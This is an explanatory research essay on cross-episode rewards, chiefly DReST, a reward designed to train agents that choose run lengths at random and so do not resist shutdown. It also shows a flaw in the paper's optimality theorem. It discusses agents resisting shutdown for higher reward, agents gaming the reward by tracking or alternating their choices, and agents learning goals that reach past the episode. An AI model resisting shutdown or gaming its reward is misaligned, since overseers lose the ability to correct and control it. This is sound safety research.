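# Shaping agent dispositions with rewards that depend on behavior across many episodes

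## Episodes, rewards and what counts as a stable disposition

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what happens when it acts and making high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is a number called the reward. Training is usually divided into episodes, each a single run through a task from start to end, and the task resets before the next attempt. The reward in an episode almost always depends only on what the agent did in that episode. A cross-episode reward also depends on the agent's choices in earlier episodes.

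Shaping some tendencies requires a reward that depends on many episodes, because no single episode can show them. Suppose one agent flips a coin to choose between two options, and another always takes the first. In an episode where the coin flip selects the first option, the two agents behave the same way, so a reward computed from that episode alone must be the same for both.

Much of the interest in rewards that depend on behavior across episodes comes from work on shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) want agents that are neutral about how soon their run ends. They argue that, with some further assumptions, such an agent would not give anything up to keep itself running. They define preference purely by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses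 between the two at random. They therefore try to train agents to choose randomly between ending early and ending late. But a reward that depends on past choices may instead teach an agent to keep count of those choices and pick whichever option earns more reward given the count.

### One choice, two run lengths

In a simple example, an agent moves through a small maze with coins in it and a button near the entrance. The run ends after four steps unless the agent presses the button, which extends it to eight. The two choices are called short and long, and for now we assume that either one leads to coins worth two points.

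The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can distinguish. In the maze, the relevant probability is that of choosing long, which is one for an agent that always presses the button and one half for an agent that flips a coin. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor between zero and one for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.99, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away counts as 0.86. At a factor of zero, the agent is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts.

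REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly. After each episode, it raises the probability of whatever the agent did by an amount that grows with the return. If choosing long returns three points and choosing short returns one point, long gets larger increases and its probability climbs toward 1. If both return two points, the changes cancel on average and the probability wanders, with nothing to hold it at one half. Most versions also subtract a baseline, roughly a typical return, so that only better-than-usual results raise a choice's probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that this reduces noise without biasing the direction of the update.

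A single return is still noisy because it depends on luck. Actor-critic methods therefore replace it with a value estimate, learned by a component called the critic. This is the return the agent can expect from a given situation, averaged over all the ways the rest of the run might go. In the maze, the critic would soon settle on a value of two points for the starting square. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) presents using a value estimate as a remedy for the inefficiency and instability of plain policy gradients.

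Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which choices earned which rewards. For example, the button press near the start of an episode helps the agent collect a coin on the seventh step. REINFORCE handles this crudely, by crediting each action with all the reward that comes after it and none that came before. Within-episode credit counts later rewards only until the episode ends, while whole-series credit also includes a choice's effect on rewards in later episodes.

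### How a record breaks the Markov assumption

Textbook theory models a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation and the reward depend only on the current situation and action. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks where this assumption fails and the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. One of their examples is a chatbot conversation, where a "yes" makes sense only given what was said earlier.

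Now change the pay in the maze. A run length that differs from the previous episode's earns two points, and a repeat earns one. The reward now reads a record, which here holds a single fact, the agent's last choice. The designer keeps the record going over a series of episodes, then wipes it and starts another series. (The papers on DReST, a reward that shrinks when an agent repeats a choice, call the episodes "mini-episodes" and the series a "meta-episode". Thornley and colleagues remark that the meta-episode is closer to what the field traditionally calls an episode, because no reward reaches across its boundary.)

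The designer can easily restore the Markov assumption by writing the agent's last choice on the wall of the maze, so that the visible situation again determines the reward. Without that note, the agent sees the same maze and the same button every time, but choosing long earns two points on one occasion and one on the next, for no visible reason.

A critic has particular trouble here because the value of choosing long is not fixed. If the agent has recently chosen only long, then long is worth one point and short is worth two. If the agent switches to choosing short, these values eventually reverse. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, feared that the critic's estimates would oscillate and make training unstable, although two actor-critic methods did learn to choose fairly randomly in the paper's small mazes. Thornley and colleagues had expected the changing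 estimates to help, because an option loses value when the agent overuses it, which pushes the policy toward random choice.

### Why designers normally keep episodes apart

The usual formal set-up rules all of this out. In the version that *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses, every episode begins from the same initial state, and how a policy plays out in one episode does not depend on the policies in earlier ones. Part of the appeal is convenience, because each episode is a new sample of the same problem.

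There is also a safety argument, which matters more here. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a very capable agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent picks actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then the agent has received all of the episode's reward, so gaining influence over the outside world cannot increase the reward it maximizes. The agent is an idealization that would need far too much computation to run, but the argument does not depend on how capable it is.

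*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", contains a theorem of the same kind about single steps. In a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to a reward that counts toward the decision. An ordinary agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. If only the present step's rewards count, no such path runs through later states or rewards, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

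Training can penalize an agent for ignoring consequences that occur after the episode its designer had in mind. *Scheming AIs* (2023) therefore distinguishes the period a designer would naturally call an episode, such as a game of chess, from the period over which training actually applies this penalty.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test for this gap. Restated as a choice between short and long runs, their task gives the agent half a point less for a short run but adds a full point to the next episode, whatever the agent does then. The agent cannot see its previous choice. Always choosing short earns half a point more per episode than always choosing long, even though long earns more within any single episode. Agents trained using REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero almost always chose long. When the researchers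 added an outer learning procedure that optimized total reward over several episodes, agents began to choose short.

Q-learning, a method that picks actions by their estimated value, gave a stranger result. It too had a discount factor of zero, yet in three of five runs the agent kept making the sacrifice 80 to 90 percent of the time. The proposed explanation is that the agent mostly repeated its earlier choices. Its short runs therefore tended to follow other short runs and collect the bonus those had left behind, so the agent overestimated the value of short runs.

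Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behavior would earn more reward. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn that behavior, and revealed if it would. Their results mean that changing the learning procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

Even a well-enforced episode boundary limits only the pressure that training applies. *Scheming AIs* describes an agent that is trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes but might learn the goal of collecting them for all time. Both goals could score equally well in training. Scoring an agent one episode at a time therefore ensures only that training doesn't reward it for influencing later episodes. Using a cross-episode reward means deliberately giving up some of that protection, and how much depends on the reward's design.

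### Three choices the designer makes

The designer first decides what the record contains. In the maze it holds only the last choice. It could instead hold a running tally, with two points for choosing a length that is behind or level and one point for choosing the length that is ahead. An agent that cannot see the record learns the same behavior under both schemes, because it can do no better than flip a coin. An agent that can read the record will alternate strictly when it holds only the last choice, but with a tally it can take either length whenever the two are level. How the reward uses the record also matters. Krueger and colleagues also recorded the last choice, but their bonus gave the agent no reason to vary its choices.

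In the maze, what makes the biggest difference is whether the agent can see its earlier choices. An agent that chooses by coin flip repeats itself half the time, so it averages one and a half points per episode. An agent that knows its last choice can switch every time and collect two points. It can learn this without whole-series credit, because the extra point for switching arrives in the same episode as the switch. A memoryless agent, which cannot see or remember earlier episodes, cannot alternate because it doesn't know which option it chose last. Cullen and colleagues describe their method as combining lower reward for repeats, which trains the agent to vary its choice, with hiding its earlier choices, which prevents it from varying them in a fixed pattern.

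How far credit extends makes no difference when long and short runs are worth the same. But if a long run is worth three points, a short run is worth one, and any repeat earns half, four kinds of agent show three different behaviors under the same rule (averages are points per episode over a long series).

| | Within-episode credit | Whole-series credit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot see its last choice | Always long (1.5) | Long three times in four, at random (1.625) |
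| Agent sees its last choice | Always long (1.5) | Strict alternation (2) |

With within-episode credit, a long run is the better choice whatever came before. After a long run, another long run earns a reward of 1.5 and a short one earns 1. After a short run, a long run earns 3 and another short one earns 0.5. The penalty for repeats therefore doesn't produce any variety. Whole-series credit also counts a short run's effect on the next episode, where it restores the reward for a long run to 3. An agent with no memory of its last choice can exploit this only by choosing at random. Choosing long half the time averages 1.5, the same as always choosing long, and the best fixed probability of choosing long is three-quarters. An agent that sees its last choice does better still by alternating between short and long runs, which earns 1 and then 3, for an average of 2.

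That last agent takes equal numbers of short and long runs, just as a coin-flipper would, but it takes the short ones only to increase the reward for the long ones.

### Telling a disposition from a count

A stable disposition is a tendency that stays the same whatever the record contains and persists after the reward is removed. Tracking means choosing differently depending on the record. Both are defined by behavior, so an experimenter can check for them without a theory of how the agent works internally.

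A test for tracking changes only the record the agent sees. The experimenter turns off learning, shows the agent an invented history in which its last run was long, and measures how often it now chooses long. The experimenter then repeats this with a history in which the last run was short. The coin-flipper chooses long about half the time in both conditions. The alternator never chooses long after a long run and always does after a short one. An agent that chooses long three times in four under either history also passes, since a stable disposition doesn't have to be an even split. Detecting a small dependence on history takes many episodes. With a hundred episodes in each condition, chance alone will typically separate a coin-flipper's two rates by about seven percentage points, and with a thousand by about two.

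This test is almost uninformative for a memoryless agent. The agent cannot see the record, so it would pass regardless of what it had learned. A more informative version gives the agent something it never had in training, such as a line in a language model's instructions stating what it chose last time. Training has taught the agent neither to use this information nor to ignore it, so it could pass or fail.

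Gaming is tracking that earns more reward while defeating the designer's purpose, so identifying it requires knowing that purpose. The alternator is a complete success if the designer wanted equal wear on two machines, but it fails if the designer wanted an agent with no preference about when its run ends, at least on Thornley and colleagues' behavioral definition, because in every episode it reliably picks one length over the other. Krueger and colleagues treat such cases as problems of specification, because a performance measure specifies the ends but not which means the designer would accept.

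The remaining check is to remove the reward. An agent that chooses with fixed odds and cannot see its rewards will not change if learning stops. Nor will it change if learning continues with a reward of zero, because plain REINFORCE then makes updates of size zero. The check is more informative for agents that see their rewards as they act, especially those produced by meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent over series of episodes so that it learns to adapt from one to the next. Such an agent may stop flipping coins as soon as the reward stops, without any change to its weights. Replacing the old reward with an ordinary one is a harsher test. If long now earns three points and short earns one regardless of history, REINFORCE will gradually turn a coin-flipper into an agent that always chooses long. Almost any learned habit would be lost this way, and the definition of a stable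 disposition does not require surviving this test.

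## DReST, a reward that shrinks when an agent repeats a choice

DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, is the cross-episode reward that researchers have tested most directly as a way to shape a disposition. A trajectory is everything that happens in one run, and its length is the number of steps before the run ends. DReST counts how often the agent has chosen each run length so far in the series and reduces the reward for lengths the agent has overused. Thornley and colleagues designed it to produce an agent that picks its run length at random and then does as well as it can in the time it has.

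### What the reward is for

The goal is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A POST agent reliably picks the better of two runs of the same length, but it never reliably picks one run length over another. In the maze, it prefers a long run that collects two points to a long run that collects one, but it chooses at random between either of those and a short run that collects one point.

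A POST agent's lack of preference between a short run and a long one differs from ordinary indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two meals will choose the first if it comes with a free dessert. A POST agent still has no preference however much one of the runs is improved, so no single scale of value can represent its choices. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

Incompleteness matters because several theorems suggest that agents will often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown, and they all assume complete preferences. If an agent is exactly indifferent between ending now and ending later, even one extra coin in the later run will make it want to continue.

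Training an agent to prefer short runs might not make it safer, because the agent might accept a loss to be shut down sooner. Thornley and colleagues point out that a capable agent could bring about its shutdown by behaving badly on purpose.

### From random choice to leaving shutdown alone

In the maze, pressing the button determines how long the run lasts, but outside it an agent can usually only make early shutdown more or less likely. Suppose a short run is worth two points, a long run is worth six, and the run has a 90 percent chance of being short. The agent can cut that chance to 10 percent by resisting shutdown, but resisting lowers its score by one point however long the run lasts. Resisting raises its average score from 2.4 to 4.6, so an agent that maximizes its average score will resist.

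Thornley and colleagues argue that a POST agent won't. They first extend its lack of preference from single runs to gambles, so that it has no preference between whatever a short run might bring and whatever a long run might bring. This step has three conditions:

- The agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the one to some possible outcome of the other.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
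- If it has any preferences between gambles whose possible run lengths only partly overlap, it has them in the clearest cases.

They then assume that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability among them. In their example, an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick a free flavor, and a customer with no preference between the flavors won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. The agent therefore compares its options one run length at a time. Allowing shutdown gives two points instead of one if the run is short, and six instead of five if it is long, so the agent allows it.

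To conclude that the agent never resists, they also assume that resisting always uses up something the agent could have spent on its goals, and that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. They also assume that a competent agent never rules out any run length. Otherwise it might treat resisting as a choice between two definite run lengths, as in the maze, and choose at random whether to resist.

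The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the agent won't spend resources to shift the odds. The best support for this assumption is that an agent that violates it wastes resources. Such an agent chooses at random when it can have either outcome without spending anything, but elsewhere it spends resources to make one outcome more likely. Thornley and colleagues prove that another policy would give the agent more of what it prefers, because it could have shifted the odds just by changing its own random choices. This holds even if those choices aren't evenly split. An agent that chooses long 70 percent of the time could also have chosen long more often without spending anything.

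They also expect ordinary training to discourage such payments, because an agent that still chooses at random after training usually does so when its user doesn't care which option it picks. That reason is weaker for a DReST agent, because its designer rewarded the randomness, perhaps in cases where the user would have been better off with a long run every time. The paper calls the argument "somewhat speculative" and proposes testing whether agents built on language models satisfy its assumptions.

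### The formula

In episode i of a series, the reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

where

- c is the value of the coin;
- m is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose;
- λ (lambda) is a constant strictly between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the main experiments;
- N is the number of earlier episodes in the series in which the agent chose this same run length;
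- k is the number of run lengths available.

The fraction c/m, which the designers call the preliminary reward, puts long and short runs on an equal footing. In the paper's main example, the best short run collects a coin worth two points and the best long run collects a coin worth three. After the division, both earn 1. (If later coins count for less because of an ordinary discount factor, m includes that discount too, so the best run of each length still has a return of 1.)

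The rest of the formula is a multiplier that depends on the agent's earlier choices. Its exponent is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, minus the (i − 1)/k times it would have chosen it if it had spread its i − 1 earlier choices evenly over the k lengths. Since λ is less than 1, the multiplier is below 1 if the agent has chosen the length more often than an even split would give, and above 1 if it has chosen it less often.

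The term (i − 1)/k keeps rewards from fading as the series goes on. Suppose an agent has chosen long 31 times and short 31 times. Without the term, its next run would earn 0.9 to the power 31, or about 4 percent, of the preliminary reward. With the term, the exponent is 31 − 62/2 = 0, and the run earns the full amount. The term is the same for every run length within an episode, so it doesn't affect which length earns more reward.

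The table shows six episodes for an agent, with λ = 0.9 and two run lengths. The agent always collects the best coin available, so c/m is 1 and the reward equals the multiplier.

| Episode (i) | Choice | N | (i − 1)/2 | Exponent | Multiplier | Multiplier for the other length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | Long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.949 | 1.054 |
| 3 | Short | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.111 | 0.900 |
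| 4 | Long | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.949 | 1.054 |
| 5 | Long | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.900 | 1.111 |
| 6 | Short | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.171 | 0.854 |

The six rewards add up to 6.08. In episodes 2, 4 and 5, the agent chose the length it had already chosen more often, and received a smaller reward than the other length would have given. With two lengths, each additional long run lowers the reward for long relative to short by 10 percent. The loss from a single repeat is therefore small, but it grows if the agent keeps choosing the same length.

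This cumulative effect also makes the reward tolerant of errors in m. Outside a maze, a designer will rarely know m, the most that an agent could have achieved. Thornley and colleagues suggest estimating it from the agent's actual results, and argue that a rough estimate is enough. Suppose the estimate is poor, and a long run still gives three times the reward of a short one before the multiplier. With λ = 0.9, a short run gives the higher reward once the agent has taken 11 more long runs than short ones, because 3 × 0.9^11 is about 0.94. With λ = 0.5, a difference of two runs is enough.

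A smaller λ thus corrects larger errors, but it can produce very large rewards. If an agent chooses long 63 times and then short once, the reward for the short choice is multiplied by about 28 with λ = 0.9 and by about three billion with λ = 0.5. Thornley and colleagues report that very large rewards make training unstable, and they capped rewards at 5 when comparing different values of λ and series lengths.

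### Why the agent must not be able to tell episodes apart

Reducing the reward for repeated choices gives an agent a reason to vary its run length, but not to do so at random. The formula shows this over the same six episodes, again for agents that always collect the best coin.

An agent that always chooses long earns 1 + 0.949 + 0.900 + 0.854 + 0.810 + 0.768 = 5.28. An agent that rotates strictly, starting with long, earns 1 for each long run and 1.054 for each short run, for a total of 6.16. An agent that flips a coin earns 6.02 on average. Each earlier episode has a 50% chance of matching the current run length, which multiplies the current reward by 0.9, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged, so the average factor is 0.95. The normalizing term divides this by the square root of 0.9, giving about 1.0014 for each earlier episode, so the average reward stays just above 1 throughout.

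Rotating therefore earns more than flipping a coin, and an agent that can rotate has an incentive to do so. In a Markov decision process, where the agent can see everything its future rewards depend on, at least one optimal policy involves no randomness. Writing the record on the wall of the maze would restore the Markov assumption, but the agent would then have no need to choose randomly.

An agent can rotate between options without seeing the tally. If it knows the episode number, it can choose the long option in odd episodes and the short one in even episodes. Any other detail that changes predictably from one episode to the next would also work. So DReST requires both that the reward fall with repetition and that the agent be unable to tell the episodes of a series apart.

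Thornley and colleagues meet the second requirement by returning the agent to an identical maze each time. The agent observes only its own position, which coins remain and whether the button is still there. Cullen and colleagues' neural-network agents see more, including the walls, the number of steps left and the maze as it looked at the start of the episode. They need to see the starting maze because k and m depend on what was available then. Nothing they see gives them information about earlier episodes.

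An agent in this position has to use the same probabilities in every episode. Its expected reward is 6.02 if it chooses by a fair coin flip and 5.28 if it always chooses long. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one episode, the best policy for such an agent chooses each option with equal probability and collects everything available in each episode.

The shutdown argument also wouldn't cover a rotating agent, because such an agent reliably picks one run length in each episode. The assumption that an agent won't give anything up to shift probabilities applies only to agents without a preference, so it doesn't rule out this agent giving something up for a longer run.

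### Measuring randomness and competence

Two scores measure how close an agent comes to the goal. NEUTRALITY, which the papers write in capitals to separate it from the everyday word, measures how random the choice of run length is. It is the Shannon entropy of that choice. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each run length by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

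NEUTRALITY = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, the score is 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice and 1 for an even split. With four lengths, the maximum is 2.

USEFULNESS measures how well the agent does in the time it has chosen. For each run length, divide the average value of the coins the agent collects by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Then average these fractions, weighting each by the probability that the agent chooses that length:

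USEFULNESS = Σ p(l) × (average collected in runs of length l) / (maximum for length l)

In the maze with no discount for delay, the best short run collects two points and the best long run collects three. Suppose an agent chooses long three times in four and collects three points in every long run. In its short runs, it collects two points half the time and nothing otherwise. Its NEUTRALITY is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81. Its USEFULNESS is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The table compares it with two agents that never miss a coin.

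| Agent | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long, never misses | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Even split, never misses | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Long three times in four, misses half of its short-run coins | 0.81 | 0.875 | 2.5 |

The agent that splits its choices evenly has a perfect USEFULNESS score but collects half a point less, on average, than the agent that always chooses long. Thornley and colleagues defined the score this way because a score that only counted coins would reward a preference for long runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the forgone coins are a large sacrifice to make for safety.

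NEUTRALITY barely changes near an even split, so an agent that chooses long 60 percent of the time still scores 0.97. The definition uses the agent's probabilities within an episode, so an agent that strictly alternates between long and short scores 0, but counting its choices over a whole series would give it a score of 1. The count is a fair estimate for a memoryless agent, because its probabilities never change between episodes, but if the agent has memory, the experimenter also has to check whether its choices depend on the record of earlier episodes.

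Neither score depends on when in a run the agent makes its random choice. In one of the mazes that Thornley and colleagues built, the agent chooses the run length at the last moment, and in another it makes the choice gradually over many moves. DReST rewards even odds overall, so the agent doesn't have to choose evenly at any particular square.

### Other ways to train a random choice

Thornley and colleagues list three alternatives that they intend to compare with DReST:

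- Constrained policy optimization maximizes reward subject to a limit set by the designer, which could be a minimum level of NEUTRALITY.
- A penalty can discourage the agent's probabilities from moving away from those of a fixed random policy, known as the reference policy.
- Training can directly maximize a weighted sum of USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY, which amounts to rewarding entropy in the choice of run length.

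These methods can work without a record of the agent's past choices, because they can use the policy's probabilities directly. DReST has to infer those probabilities from choices over many episodes. If the reward doesn't depend on a record, the agent also can't exploit a count of its past choices.

DReST is easier to use in large environments than a method that calculates NEUTRALITY and USEFULNESS exactly. The exact calculation combines the agent's probabilities with a complete description of how the environment responds to each action, which is practical in a small maze but not in a large or open-ended task. DReST requires only a count of the run lengths chosen and an estimate of m.

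That advantage is largest when the choice of run length is spread over many steps. If an agent makes that choice in a single step, such as by answering a multiple-choice question, its designer may be able to read the relevant probability directly from the policy. Approximate versions of the alternatives might also scale, but a penalty for departing from a random policy requires choosing that policy carefully. If it moves at random everywhere, the penalty will also discourage the agent from heading reliably toward the coins.

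## Proofs about optimal behavior when the agent cannot see its history

When an agent cannot tell two situations apart, it has to follow the same rule in both, and the best rule may involve choosing at random. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a well-known example. An absent-minded driver is going home on a highway with two identical exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. Missing both means a night in a motel, worth 1. At each exit, the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier one.

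A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. If the driver passes each exit with probability p, the average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². The highest average payoff is 4/3, at p = 2/3, so choosing at random with this probability is better than either fixed rule.

Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in a puzzle that this plan creates. A driver who follows the plan and reaches an exit should think it 60 percent likely to be the first, and on one natural way of calculating, would now prefer to drive on only a third of the time. Theorems about optimal policies avoid the puzzle because they compare plans by their payoff from start to finish.

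Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan made a similar point about reinforcement learning in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). In a simple version of their example, an agent moves between two rooms that look the same. In the first room, action A earns a point and takes the agent to the other room, while action B loses a point and leaves it there. In the second room, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that always chooses A wins at most one point and then loses one at every step. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin at each step averages zero. An agent that could see which room it was in would alternate between A and B and win a point at every step.

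DReST puts a memoryless agent in much the same position, because the agent can't see its past choices. But these examples don't show that even odds are best, since the driver's best odds are two to one.

### What the theorem says

The claim that the best odds for DReST are exactly even comes from Thornley and colleagues, who prove in Theorem 5.1 that in any series of more than one episode, every policy with the highest expected return is maximally USEFUL and maximally NEUTRAL. The return is the plain sum of the rewards the agent receives in each episode.

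The theorem is easy to check with two episodes and two run lengths. The first run always has a multiplier of 1, and the second earns less if it has the same length as the first, so the agent should make a repeat as unlikely as possible. If it chooses the long run with probability p in each episode, the chance of a repeat is p² + (1 − p)², which is smallest when p is one half.

The proof for longer series has two parts. The first, which is sound, concerns USEFULNESS. The multiplier is always positive, so whichever length the agent chooses, collecting more of the available coins increases its return. The best policy must therefore collect all the available coins in each length it ever chooses.

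The second part compares an uneven policy with an even one by changing one episode at a time. Suppose an agent chooses the longer of two lengths 70 percent of the time in all 64 episodes. The argument makes the odds even in the last episode, then in the last two, and so on back to the first. If no step lowers the expected return and at least one raises it, the agent with even odds throughout has a higher expected return than the original. The same argument applies to any pair of lengths with unequal probabilities, so only a policy that chooses all lengths with equal probability could be optimal.

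A memoryless agent couldn't carry out the policies in the middle of this chain, because it would need to know when to switch from 70/30 to 50/50. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge this. The limitation doesn't affect the proof, which only needs to compare the two ends of the chain.

### The step that fails

Each step changes the odds in a single episode. Take the tenth episode. The nine before it still have 70/30 odds, and the 54 after it already have even odds. Changing the tenth episode affects the return in two ways:

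- It raises the expected reward in the tenth episode. The agent has probably chosen short less often so far, so short has the higher multiplier on average, and the agent now chooses it more often.
- It changes the record that the later episodes inherit, and so changes the rewards in those episodes.

Inequality (10) in the paper's appendix states that the second effect is never negative, on the grounds that the total probability of choosing one of the two lengths is the same in every episode with or without the change. This keeps the average total count the same, but the reward depends on λ raised to the power of each count. With λ = 0.9, the first run of a given length lowers the multiplier for the next by 0.1, from 1 to 0.9, while the second lowers it by only 0.09, to 0.81. The drops shrink because λ^N is a convex function of N. An agent about to choose between the two lengths with equal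 probability therefore expects more reward if its record is uneven than if it is balanced with the same total.

Three episodes are enough to show this. Suppose the agent chooses long in the first episode and will flip a coin in the third. The normalizing term is the same for both lengths in the third episode, so we can leave it out for now.

- If the agent is certain to choose long in the second episode, the record will be two long runs and no short ones. The coin flip in the third episode then gives an average multiplier of (1 + λ²)/2, which is 0.905 when λ = 0.9.
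- If it flips a coin in the second episode, the record is equally likely to be two long runs or one of each. The average multiplier in the third episode is then (1 + λ²)/4 + λ/2, or 0.9025.

The first is higher by (1 − λ)²/4, which is positive for every λ below 1. Making the odds even in the second episode therefore lowers the reward in the third, and inequality (10) has the wrong sign.

The theorem still holds in a series this short, because the change gains about 19 times as much in the second episode as it loses in the third. But in a longer series the loss recurs in every later episode. Suppose the change gains an amount G in the episode where it occurs. With two lengths, the loss t episodes later is

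G × (1 − λ)/2 × (1 − (1 − λ)/2)^(t − 1) × λ^(−t/2)

With λ = 0.9, this is about 5 percent of G each time. Making the odds even in an episode therefore reduces the total if 19 or more episodes follow it. In the 64-episode example, the step that changes the tenth episode reduces the total.

The appendix contains another error, which would be harmless on its own. Its expression for the first effect keeps a term that should cancel, so the gain appears positive even in the first episode, where it is actually zero because both multipliers are 1.

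Inequality (10) appears in the version that Thornley and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025, so the step passed peer review, and it remains in their May 2026 revision. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues cited the theorem as proved. In a later write-up of new experiments on larger language models, they explain the reward without mentioning the theorem.

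### The best odds over a whole series

A theorem can be true even if its proof is faulty, so this one needs a direct test. The following calculation uses only the reward formula and does not appear in either DReST paper.

Take two run lengths and an agent that always collects everything available. It chooses long with probability p and short with probability q = 1 − p. Each earlier episode multiplies the reward for a long run by λ with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone, so the average factor is 1 − (1 − λ)p. The episodes are independent of one another, so these factors multiply. Including the normalizing term, the expected reward in episode i is

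λ^(−(i − 1)/2) × [p(1 − (1 − λ)p)^(i − 1) + q(1 − (1 − λ)q)^(i − 1)]

Adding this up over all n episodes gives the expected return for the series. The table compares three agents under the settings from the published experiments and for one longer series.

| Setting | Even odds | 70/30 | 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 episodes, λ = 0.9 (Cullen and colleagues' maze agents) | 32.7 | 30.6 | 22.9 |
| 32 episodes, λ = 0.8 (Cullen and colleagues' first language model) | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.6 |
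| 64 episodes, λ = 0.9 (Thornley and colleagues' maze agents) | 66.9 | 67.6 | 53.4 |
| 128 episodes, λ = 0.9 | 140 | 249 | 558 |

Even odds are best in the first row but not in the other three. Theorem 5.1 is therefore false as stated, and it fails at the settings Thornley and colleagues used in their experiments to test the reward.

At those settings the best odds are about 68/32, which earn roughly 1 percent more than even odds. With 128 episodes, the 90/10 agent earns about four times as much as the even one. Its frequent long runs supply only about 22 of its 558 points, and the rest comes from its rare short runs. Each short run earns a lot because the agent makes few of them, which raises the multiplier for a short run to an average of about 225 by the last episode.

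Swapping p and q leaves the return unchanged, so a 30/70 agent earns the same as a 70/30 agent.

### When even odds stop being best

The same formula shows roughly where the theorem stops holding. A small move away from even odds lowers the expected reward in episode i if i(1 − λ) is below 4 and raises it if i(1 − λ) is above 4. With λ = 0.9, the product reaches 4 at episode 40, so the move raises the expected reward from episode 41 onward.

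To find the effect on the whole series, we add up the episodes. The number of earlier choices that could have built up an imbalance is i − 1, so the effect in each episode is roughly proportional to

(i − 1) × (i(1 − λ)/2 − 2)

The sum of this expression over n episodes is n(n − 1) × ((n + 1)(1 − λ)/6 − 1). It becomes positive when

(n + 1)(1 − λ) > 6

Beyond that point, the agent can increase its return by moving slightly away from even odds in either direction. The point is at about 59 episodes when λ = 0.9 and about 11 when λ = 0.5. With k run lengths instead of two, the 6 becomes 3k, so even odds remain a local maximum for more episodes as k grows.

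For the three published settings in the table, the left-hand side is 3.3, 6.6 and 6.5. The newer experiments by Cullen and colleagues, on the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also used series of 32. At that length, under the rule, even odds stop being best when λ falls below about 0.82.

Just past the threshold, the best policy is still quite random. Odds of 68/32 give a NEUTRALITY of 0.90, and the 70/30 odds that are best for 32 episodes with λ = 0.8 give 0.88. Thornley and colleagues' argument about shutdown also applies to uneven odds, so Cullen and colleagues gave NEUTRALITY less weight than USEFULNESS when tuning their maze agents. At the published settings, the mistake removes the guarantee of even odds but weakens the case for the reward only a little.

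The damage is greater with a longer series. For 128 episodes with λ = 0.9, odds of about 90/10 are close to the best and give a NEUTRALITY of 0.47. As the series grows further, the best policy chooses its rarer length less and less often.

This conflicts with the usual way of tuning the reward. Thornley and colleagues advise making λ small enough, and the series long enough, to give the agent an adequate incentive to be NEUTRAL. They warn against going too far only because it can make training unstable. But for an agent that maximizes its return over the whole series, going too far also moves the best odds away from even. Their suggestion of lowering λ when a designer can't estimate how much each run length is worth has the same problem.

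Capping rewards makes extreme odds less attractive but doesn't make the theorem hold. In the 128-episode example, applying Thornley and colleagues' cap of 5 to the multiplier would bring the 90/10 agent's return below 90. The 70/30 agent would still earn about 165, compared with about 140 for the 50/50 agent.

These proofs concern the policy with the highest return, which training may not find. The agents that Thornley and colleagues trained on 64-episode series learned to choose at close to even odds, probably because their updates credited each choice only with reward from the same episode.

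### Removing the normalizing term

The normalizing term is harmless within a single episode, but over a series it makes later runs worth more than earlier ones. The longer an agent chooses only long runs, the more reward its first short run earns. An agent can therefore get more reward by mostly avoiding one length until late in the series. A memoryless agent can't time its choices, but it can get some of the benefit by rarely choosing one length throughout the series.

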